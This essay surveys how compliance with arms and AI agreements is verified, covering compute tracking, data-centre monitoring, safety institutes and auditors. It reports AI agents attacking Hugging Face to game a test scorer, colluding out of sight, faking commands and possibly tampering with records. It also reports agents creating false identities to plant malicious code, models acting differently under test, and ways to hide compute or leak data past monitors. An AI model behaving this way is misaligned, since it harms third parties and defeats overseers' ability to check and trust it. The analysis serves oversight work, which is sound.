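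The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has rules that limit what inspectors can see. A member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. Under "managed access", the inspected state may cover equipment, put away papers and restrict sample analysis to testing for banned chemicals. It may also limit inspectors to some of the rooms, which they pick at random. If it withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that it is complying.

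The Chemical Weapons Convention's limits on inspectors' access protect trade and military secrets, but they can make cheating easier to hide. If inspectors may enter only 20 of 100 rooms, chosen at random, they have a 20% chance of entering the one room that contains evidence. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the limits remain untested in the cases where suspicion is strongest.

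All these methods require trust in the monitor. A state that sees only a green light can't examine the evidence behind it, so it must trust that the monitor would report a violation. The inspected state must trust that no other information leaks out. A monitor that sees everything is also an attractive target for spies. The CIA infiltrated the United Nations teams that inspected Iraq in the 1990s, and reportedly used the teams' visits to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein.

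A machine is easier to trust than a person because both sides can test it. Suppose the inspected state supplies ten identical information barriers. The inspectors choose one at random to use and take the other nine apart. If the state has rigged one, it has a 10% chance of escaping detection, because the inspectors might choose that one to use. If it has rigged two or more, the inspectors will find at least one, as long as the tampering is visible. They never open the barrier that measured a real warhead, so they learn nothing secret.

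### When is refusal a sign of guilt?

How much a refusal reveals depends on how often innocent states refuse. Suppose other governments think there is a 30% chance that a state is cheating, and that a cheating state would refuse inspection 95% of the time. If innocent states refuse only 5% of the time, a refusal raises the chance of cheating to 89%. If innocent states with powerful enemies refuse 70% of the time, a refusal raises the chance only to 37%.

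Iraq shows what can happen when governments mistake a regime's efforts to protect itself for cheating. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to restart them once sanctions ended. Yet it kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam's palaces and at sites belonging to the office in charge of his personal security. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, though some intelligence analysts suggested it was meant to protect Saddam.

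The choice of sites could not settle the matter, because the same security office was also responsible for hiding weapons programmes. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. Their conclusion assumes that Washington mainly wanted reassurance about weapons, which is doubtful given its efforts to overthrow Saddam.

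A monitor can learn more from a refusal by first offering access that protects a state's legitimate secrets. Innocent states then have less reason to refuse, while cheats have as much reason as before. If the offer lowered the refusal rate of innocent states from 70% to 10%, the probability that a refusing state is cheating would rise from 37% to 80%. The offer would also make it fairer to treat obstruction as a violation, as the governments in Maggi's model do.

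The offer works as a test only if the state believes the protection is real. Iraq had good reason to doubt this after the CIA infiltrated the inspection teams. Iran has a similar worry, because the Agency's confidential reports go to governments that bombed it or threaten to do so again. A promise to keep the uranium's location out of those reports might ease that worry, but only if Iran trusted the inspectors to keep it.

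## Could a verifier of computing power make cheating on an AI agreement visible?

An agreement to limit AI would need something inspectors can count, as nuclear inspectors count plutonium and uranium. Most proposals use computing power, or compute. A compute verifier is a body or technical system that checks where AI chips are and what they are doing. No international agreement has one yet, so the evidence consists of designs, small experiments and a few pilot systems.

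A company creates an AI model by training it, which means adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until it performs well. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is easier to define and measure.

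Training a leading model also takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, only three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced machines for printing chips. But chips are harder to police than plutonium in one respect, because an operator can use the same data centre to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a prohibited model in the afternoon.

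Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the verifier's job into parts that resemble the IAEA's. The verifier has to check that what operators declare is true and permitted, and that they have left nothing out, whether secret work in a declared data centre or an undeclared data centre.

### Where are the chips?

The United States restricts exports of AI chips, so it already has a reason to track them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses methods that the government, exporters or auditors could introduce within about a year, and suggests that an international agreement could later use them too. The table gives the paper's ratings of five ways to check a chip's location.

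| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Inspection by remote video | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, during setup only |
| Asking owners to return random chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Measuring signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

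Inspectors learn more from a visit if they know which chips should be there, so Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of serial numbers and owners. Inspectors must also check that the equipment they see is genuine. American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and deceived inspectors about what was on site.

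With a register, a verifier could pick chips at random and give the owner a day or two to send them in, which leaves little time to fetch them from another country. If an owner had secretly sold 5% of its chips, a request for 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The burden would be small for a large owner. At one American supercomputing centre, about 0.45% of such chips needed replacing each year, and at that rate an owner of 100,000 chips would already be swapping about 450 a year.

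The signal-delay method uses a secret key built into each chip. A server at a known location sends a message that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at roughly 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. A slow reply is less informative, because the chip may be far away or the network may be slow. The method also requires servers and connections that nobody has tampered with, and it can't locate a chip that is still in a warehouse.

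Engineers have tested a simple version on Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, and Nvidia is developing its own version for a newer generation of chips. A network of servers would cost an estimated $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require some form of location check on exported AI chips.

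### Could someone hide a data centre?

These checks work only for chips that the verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million of these to specific companies. Many of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that a government could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think that identifying them would leave around a million chips unaccounted for.

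About 1% of those would fill a data centre as powerful as 10,000 H100s. That is roughly the smallest size that satellites can reliably spot, because such a building needs an unusually large cooling plant. A computer program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. This is only one study, and it used public images, so intelligence agencies may do better. But it also assumed that nobody was trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out that a determined state could conceal 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

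Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. The table gives estimates of how long hidden clusters of various sizes would take to reach that limit if their chips ran at half their top speed.

| Size in H100s | Power | What an observer might notice | Time to 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 6 hours |
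| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling plant on a small building | 2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 months |
| 16 | 0.02 MW | Two servers | 4 years |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the limit in under a month while housed in a building that looks much like any other. A verifier couldn't enforce a threshold this low with satellites alone and would also need sales records, informants and electricity data.

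New chips are easier to control than existing ones because few factories make them. If inspectors tracked every chip from the factory onwards, a hidden data centre could contain only chips made before the agreement began, and the stock of those chips grows each year without an agreement.

### What are the declared chips doing?

Once the verifier knows where a data centre is, it has to find out what runs there without learning the operator's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method based on hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can practically recover the data from its hash.

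1. Physical monitoring of the site ensures that all traffic with the outside world passes through a gateway.
2. The gateway overwrites the parts of the traffic's addressing information that could carry hidden messages, and releases everything on a fixed schedule so that the timing can't carry them either.
3. The gateway computes a hash of each batch of data and sends the verifier only the hashes. The operator gets a copy of the same optical signal and can check that nothing else is leaking out.
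4. The operator keeps the original data.
5. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which computes the hashes again and compares them.
6. The facility runs the declared model on the recorded inputs to see whether it produces the recorded outputs.

The hashes stop the operator from rewriting the record after the verifier has chosen what to test. They don't show what produced the data, so the operator could still supply the genuine traffic with a false account of how it was produced. Recomputation in the last step tests that account.

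The verifier needs to recompute only a small sample. If the operator has misreported a share p of its records, k random checks catch at least one false record with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in a thousand, whether the data centre produces a million records or a trillion. If only one record in ten thousand is false, the verifier needs ten times as many checks for the same chance. Sampling therefore works best against violations that involve a lot of traffic.

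Recomputation can also raise false alarms. Chips round numbers, and small differences in the order of their calculations can change the result, so an honest operator's outputs won't always match the verifier's exactly. The verifier has to tolerate some mismatch, but an operator could hide information within that margin. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of a bit could be hidden in each token (a word or part of one). In the worst case, this would be enough for a data centre with 200,000 chips to leak a very large model in under three days. Software that makes inference exactly repeatable could prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese company DeepSeek has published some.

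The gateway can stop large results from leaving the data centre, but it can't prevent secret work inside. It also exists only as a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. Their simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a typical data centre connection carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built hardware that cleans up traffic at that higher speed.

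A verifier can also learn about a workload without looking at its data. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current that an AI chip drew over 23.4 hours of idling, training and inference. He fitted a statistical model to the permitted work only, so that the monitor would flag anything unfamiliar. It detected all 188 episodes in which he mixed prohibited training with declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

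One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be a serious problem at full scale, because 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour. The verifier could still use the alarms to decide which work to recompute. The monitor also depends on a trustworthy recording of permitted work. Kimpson found that an incomplete recording causes constant alarms, which people would notice, but a corrupted one can make the monitor miss violations without any sign of trouble.

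Cryptography offers a third kind of evidence. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove mathematically that this model produced a given response. The paper suggests that such proofs could help verify rules on the pace of AI development. Such a proof covers only the responses it is attached to, so the verifier still needs another way to check that the chips did nothing else.

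Pilot systems are small so far. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the company's trial of network recording and recomputation on a single rack of servers. It also describes a test site run by the start-up Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team controls the test plan, tries to defeat the checks, and publishes both failures and successes. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready to deploy. On this view, a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to be switched back on.

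*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that governments needn't wait, because the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. This would avoid the engineering problems, but it raises Khrushchev's objection to test-ban inspections, that inspectors can also spy.

### A treaty with inspectors from both sides

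Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have drafted a treaty to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks, until people can do so safely. The United States and China would lead it. The draft sets these limits:

- No training run may use more than 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of an existing model may use more than 10²³.
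- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval in advance.
- Smaller runs need no approval.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

These limits are strict. Companies used four or five times 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both released in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

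An operator who wanted approval for a run would have to disclose all its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would be present at the data centre, and the run could start only if both sides agreed in writing. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods on an approved list, and they couldn't take any data away. A technical body set up by the treaty could also pause a run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

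This arrangement gives both governments a public signal, because their inspectors look at the same code in the same place. It differs from a strict third-party monitor in that the inspectors represent the parties and can block a run as well as report on it.

Suspected secret sites are a harder case. Under the draft, surprise inspections need approval from a council that at first includes only the United States and China and makes all its active decisions by consensus. This appears to let either government block an inspection of its own territory. The other would still know about the refusal and could treat it as a violation, as countries in Maggi's model do.

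### Publishing how companies divide their compute

A lighter arrangement would leave companies free to train models but make them disclose how much compute they use for it. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any plan to slow AI development needs such disclosures, because a company could use unmonitored compute to break almost any other rule. Auditors would have to verify that the company has no compute they can't see, and that it used the rest as it claims.

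*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) explains how this could work. A company would log every job its chips do, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what model and data. It would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit and sort the jobs into those that help make AI more capable and those that don't. Safety research that also makes models more capable would go in the first group. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them.

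Each disclosure would also describe, for example, 30 projects picked at random from the research that supposedly doesn't improve capabilities, with each project's chance of being picked proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project. Somebody would still have to recognise that project from its description, and Dean and Larsen admit that the boundary between the categories is hard to define.

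In Dean and Larsen's illustration, a company that isn't slowing down spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research. With a slowdown, that share falls to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They consider their basic method too weak to verify such a change, since a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% despite that motive. The 6% figure is their estimate, not a result from an audit of a real company.

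Suppose that the error means six percentage points of the company's total compute. If the company secretly returned to 66%, the change would be almost eight times the error, and auditors would almost certainly notice it. They could not reliably distinguish a rise from 20% to 23% from measurement error. An excess of six points would let a company do 30% more capabilities research than a limit of 20% allows, or 60% more than a limit of 10%, which Lifland uses as an example. The same audit is therefore less adequate when the limit is stricter.

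Frequent reports would help only if the errors were random. A company that consistently put the same kind of research in the wrong category would repeat the error every two weeks, much as a badly calibrated instrument in a plutonium plant repeats its error in each measurement.

A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also doesn't limit the amount. If a company cut that share from 66% to 20% but acquired 3.3 times as many chips, it would be doing as much of this research as before. Other companies could notice only if the disclosures included total compute.

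Unlike the single alarm discussed earlier, the disclosures would show which company had broken its promise. How much the other companies could trust the result would depend on who employed the auditors.

### Should the verifier allow any training?

A verifier can confirm that no training is happening more easily than it can tell permitted training from prohibited training. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan starts by verifying inference only and adds verified training later.

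Racks of chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging large updates to it, whereas inference mostly involves sending text in and out. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers whether governments could use this difference to slow training while still allowing inference. They would disconnect the cables between racks, limit the remaining connections, erase the chips' memory from time to time and recompute a sample of the outputs. These steps might be quick to introduce, but the paper's author knows of no prototype that performs well enough.

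In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) accepts that this work is useful but warns against putting most of the technical and political effort into it. Checking that a training run stays below an agreed size is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

The kind of verifier governments need depends on the agreement they are willing to sign. A verifier for inference only would suit a complete pause on training, but it would be little use for an agreement like Dean and Larsen's, in which companies keep a fifth of their compute for capabilities research. If engineers build only that kind, governments that want just a slowdown could be left without a suitable verifier.

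Even a complete pause on training would not stop all AI research. Dean and Larsen count inference as capabilities research when a company uses it to generate training data or to run AI systems that do research. Lifland warns that if a pause stops training but not the search for better methods, companies will save up those methods and progress will jump when training resumes.

Researchers from both countries have tried to work out what their governments might accept. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) think that verification could expand the scope for cooperation on risks that cross borders. They discuss three approaches that could complement each other, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Auditors, FlashProve and the gateway for data centre traffic look like examples of these, respectively. The team says the methods vary in maturity and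 presents none as ready for a treaty. It expects that finding practical arrangements acceptable to both sides will take more research, testing, and talks with public authorities and companies. It also recommends turning broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and considers how the two countries could develop the technology in a way that both trust.

### What could escape a compute verifier?

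A state that wanted to cheat would avoid the data centres that inspectors were watching, just as Iraq built its bomb programme away from its declared nuclear plants. Better monitoring of declared chips wouldn't deter a state that expected to keep a data centre hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that the proposals focused more on chips already under control than on finding hidden ones.

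Better algorithms would weaken the limits even if nobody hid anything. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a developer could match a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today with 1/27 of the computation. Sixteen H100s, which would need four years today, could then do it in under two months. After a little over four years, the same model would take less than 10²² operations, and the draft treaty would let anyone train it without asking.

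Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A verifier that only monitors chips would not detect a new idea like this. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict some AI research too, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. That makes the task smaller, but interviews are much less precise than chip counts, and the monitoring would intrude on people.

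New uses of permitted compute may be the most difficult problem, because they needn't break any rule. The draft treaty limits training, which it defines as computation that changes the numbers inside a model. But people can also get better results from a finished model by giving it better instructions or letting it work longer on each problem. If such methods made existing models dangerous, the verifier could still truthfully report that every chip was doing permitted work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that also controlling inference, the running of finished models, would require more intrusive checks.

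The parties would then have to change the rules quickly. Under the draft, the head of the technical body can immediately tighten the limits on training, cluster size and research if waiting would be dangerous. The change lapses after thirty days unless both the United States and China approve it.

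## Could AI safety institutes and outside auditors do the job?

Records of chip use can show how much computing power went into a model, but not whether the finished model is dangerous or whether the company that made it follows its own safety rules. To find that out, somebody has to test the model, read internal records and question staff. Government institutes, non-profit evaluators and auditors already do some of this work or soon will. Nobody set them up to monitor an agreement between rivals, and the repeated-game models suggest that they would need five things to do it:

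- Access to enough evidence to notice a violation, or at least the freedom to announce, as Maggi's monitor can, that a party refused it.
- Independence from the parties, which Park's WTO has and Gujarat's auditors lacked before the reforms.
- A right to publish. Parties can coordinate a response only if they all hear the same finding and know that the others heard it.
- An agreed standard. Until the parties settle what counts as a violation, they can't tell a finding of cheating from a critic's opinion.
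- An audience able to respond. Inspectors caught North Korea in 1993, but no other state responded strongly enough to stop it.

| | What it may see | Who grants access and who pays | What it may publish | Standard it applies | Who can respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that companies share before release | Companies grant access, the government pays | Selected results | Its own confidential tests | Companies, and ministers without a general power to block a release |
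| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Models that companies choose to submit | Companies grant access, the government pays | Unclear | No published standard for a pass | The US government |
| International network of institutes | Whatever its members can see and share | Member governments | What members agree to release | Shared testing methods, still in development | Member governments |
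| METR | What a company agrees to show it | The company grants access, METR takes no fee | Its findings, after the company's redactions | Questions negotiated with the company | Anyone who reads the report |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Evidence on whether safety controls work | The company grants access and pays | Reports to the company's board | Mainly the company's internal standards | The board |

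### What government testers can tell the public

Britain launched the first state-backed AI safety institute in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the institute receives recent models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). The institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary.

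In an early policy document, the AI Safety Institute (2024), as it was then called, said it would keep its methods confidential so that nobody could game the tests, publish only some results, never declare a system safe, and leave release decisions to the companies. These are sensible rules for a research body inside a ministry, but they produce few public signals.

For example, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given the institute the early access that Google had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan answered that the government gives no "running commentary" on such things, for commercial and security reasons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By July Narayan was willing to name three companies. But as long as the government may keep quiet about who has refused, rivals can't tell a company that refuses from one that cooperates.

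The lack of an agreed standard caused a different problem in June 2026. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a House of Lords debate in which one member said the institute had found ways around the safety guardrails of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, including some that could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic released "the model" anyway, and asked the government to give the institute power to delay launches. The minister replied that the government had advised businesses and regulators on how to protect themselves. No rule required Anthropic to wait. A bad test result is evidence of cheating only if the company has promised not to release a model with that result. In this case, nobody could say whether Anthropic had broken a promise or made a judgement that its critics disliked.

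Models that suspect they are being tested may behave differently from usual, which makes any test result weaker evidence.

The parties could avoid much of this difficulty by choosing promises that are easier to check. Suppose companies agreed to give an institute every new model 30 days before release. The institute could check from its own records whether each company had complied and publish the result, without needing a theory of what makes a model safe.

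The United States has come close to such a promise without making it public or binding. In May 2026 its government announced agreements to evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (CGTN, 2026). In an order signed on 2 June, President Trump asked companies to submit their most powerful models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of the British institute, is the obvious body to run the tests. But it has no role in the order, and the department declined to answer questions about this, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. In September a coalition of organisations was still asking the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models (Americans for Responsible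 Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Without seeing the rules, a company can't rely on the review to find out whether its rivals submitted their models or what the government found.

The international network of institutes began in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. It is a forum with no inspectors of its own, and much of the cooperation happens between pairs of members. In May 2026 the British and Australian institutes agreed to work together on good testing practice and share findings, according to the AI Security Institute. If several institutes tested the same model separately, a company would find it harder to dismiss an unwelcome result, and a lenient institute would stand out. Shared methods could also become the agreed standard that the institutes now lack.

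### Auditors who report to the board

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. A company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found.

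The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The minimum internal standards for the controls are due on 31 January, so an auditor may start work before the company has written the standards it will be judged by. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which would make their audits comparable.

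None of the four layers is a public report. A board can dismiss a chief executive, so an auditor who reports to it may well make that company safer. But the accord is also a promise among rivals, each of which falls behind if it spends time on safety and the others don't. Anthropic can't learn whether Google is keeping that promise from a report that goes only to Google's board.

With a δ of 0.9 and no false alarms, a one-in-nine chance of exposure is enough to deter cheating. An auditor who catches 90% of violations would therefore deter it if about one in eight adverse findings became public. But a company that controls publication will release clean reports and withhold adverse ones, so rivals will never learn of a violation from a published report.

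Rivals might still learn something from a company's silence, but an honest company may keep quiet to protect its secrets, just as an innocent state may refuse inspectors. The six companies could solve this by all promising to publish a short statement from the auditor in a standard format, with no technical detail.

They have no legal duty to do so. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, although the text allows its measures to be made law later. The companies will also choose and pay their own auditors, as the plants in Gujarat once did, and no regulator is in place to assign auditors at random or repeat their checks.

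### Six days inside OpenAI

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has already investigated one serious incident from inside a company. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, while OpenAI was running them in a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened.

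METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, reports that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators noted in their private drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them more transcripts, for about 1,300 in all. To check for gaps, they took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. The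 sample was large enough to test this, since if missing agents had written 5% of the messages, a sample of 100 would have had a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

However, the investigators drew the sample from OpenAI's copy of the message board. The agents had also gained powers over the system by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made the copy, so they might have deleted or changed messages. METR thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out. Agents had faked commands in about 7% of the transcripts, though only in small experiments that were easy to spot. So an inspector of AI systems has to consider tampering by the systems as well as by the company.

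METR had already said that a thorough investigation would require running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators got most of the transcripts and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and the agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training.

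This shouldn't be treated as a trial run for monitoring an agreement, mainly because of its scope. OpenAI chose the dates to cover, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread and whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. A monitor would have to answer the omitted questions, because it would be checking the company's promises.

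OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. In return, METR could describe the terms of the investigation and state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. METR stated that OpenAI had not. This is a modest version of the rule in Maggi's model, since an investigator who can't publish everything can still announce that the company prevented it from doing so. An agreement on AI could easily copy this arrangement.

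METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's own models. The models did much of the analysis and made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. METR also depends on companies to let it in, which gives it a reason to be gentle even when it isn't paid. It acknowledges in its report that the fear of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders affected some editing and redaction decisions, although it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong, blames OpenAI's terms and wants investigators to have the access and editorial freedom of the US board that investigates plane crashes, if necessary by law.

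OpenAI published its own account on the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) listed what the company had still not disclosed. In a September letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of a House of Commons committee asked the British government whether its rules on reporting such incidents were adequate. The accord that the companies signed that month commits them to ensuring that models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

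METR's report may have had little to do with any of this. OpenAI had disclosed the attack on 21 July, before the investigation began, and the adequacy of its safeguards was outside METR's scope. In a lawsuit, though, a court can order a company to hand over documents that METR could only request.

### Whose inspectors would rivals accept?

*AI needs trust*, a September 2026 article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that a country with its own leading AI companies makes a poor verifier. Such a country might go easy on its own companies or use inspections to spy on foreign ones. China would have both worries about the American center.

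Britain has fewer companies to protect, but it has interests of its own. Google DeepMind is based in London, and the government told the Lords in June that it was putting £500 million into British AI firms. The AI Security Institute also shares its findings with national security partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A Chinese company asked to open its models to the institute could object that the inspection would be used for spying, as Khrushchev did about test-ban inspectors.

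Britain also depends on American goodwill. A member of the Lords said that Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to non-US citizens. In July a Commons committee warned that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). An institute that could lose its access overnight would find it hard to accuse the United States of cheating. It could more plausibly judge between American companies, most of which have no reason to think it favours their rivals.

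The United States and China could instead inspect each other, as in the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. Each government would then have a report from inspectors it trusts. But the two teams of inspectors might disagree, and other countries couldn't tell which was right. If both teams had to agree before declaring a violation, the accused country's team could block the finding. If either team could declare one alone, it could invent a violation. Mutual inspection also gives each side's secrets to the rival that could use them best.

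The Lowy Institute's article proposes that Australia contribute to verification because it has no company near the AI frontier to favour and no advanced AI programme that could use stolen secrets. Australia also has experience from the nuclear test ban. It hosts 21 stations in the network that monitors for nuclear tests, the third most of any country. When a single state was able to block the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it.

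The article concedes that China is unlikely to see an American ally as neutral, so it recommends that Australia join a multilateral body instead of acting alone. Australia's AI Safety Institute has only A$29.9 million over four years and no mandate to verify anything. The government has agreed to carry out joint safety evaluations with Anthropic, which gives Australia some expertise but also a relationship with one of the companies it might have to judge. The article suggests starting with research, including trials of verification equipment in some of Australia's 160 data centres.

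The test-ban network is a useful precedent for an international agency. It gives all the treaty's members the same data and leaves them to decide whether an explosion was a nuclear test, so it is a third-party monitor in almost the strictest sense. It has worked this way for decades even though the treaty hasn't entered into force. No single host has to be neutral, because a false reading from one country's station would conflict with readings from others. But the network can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, whereas an AI agency would need people or equipment inside data centres and companies. That access would require a treaty, and inspections could still take years to begin, as the IAEA's first inspection came five years after its founding.

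On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a set of principles called the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would promote during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. According to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), it would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, unlike the network of institutes at its founding. Governments that endorsed independent checks would still have to agree on who would carry them out and who would see the results.

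### The case for using existing institutes, and against

A new agency would take years to hire people who can test advanced AI, and many of those people already work for the institutes. According to a written answer on Parallel Parliament, the British institute had tested more than 30 models by April 2026, and some of its findings had led companies to make changes before release.

It has also published an embarrassing finding about its own work. In 122 test runs over four days in July, agents powered by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions, eWeek reports. One agent created false identities and tried, unsuccessfully, to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real software project. A body that reports its own mistakes gives outsiders some reason to believe what it reports about others. But testers who have had such an accident may be reluctant to judge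 a company harshly for a similar one.

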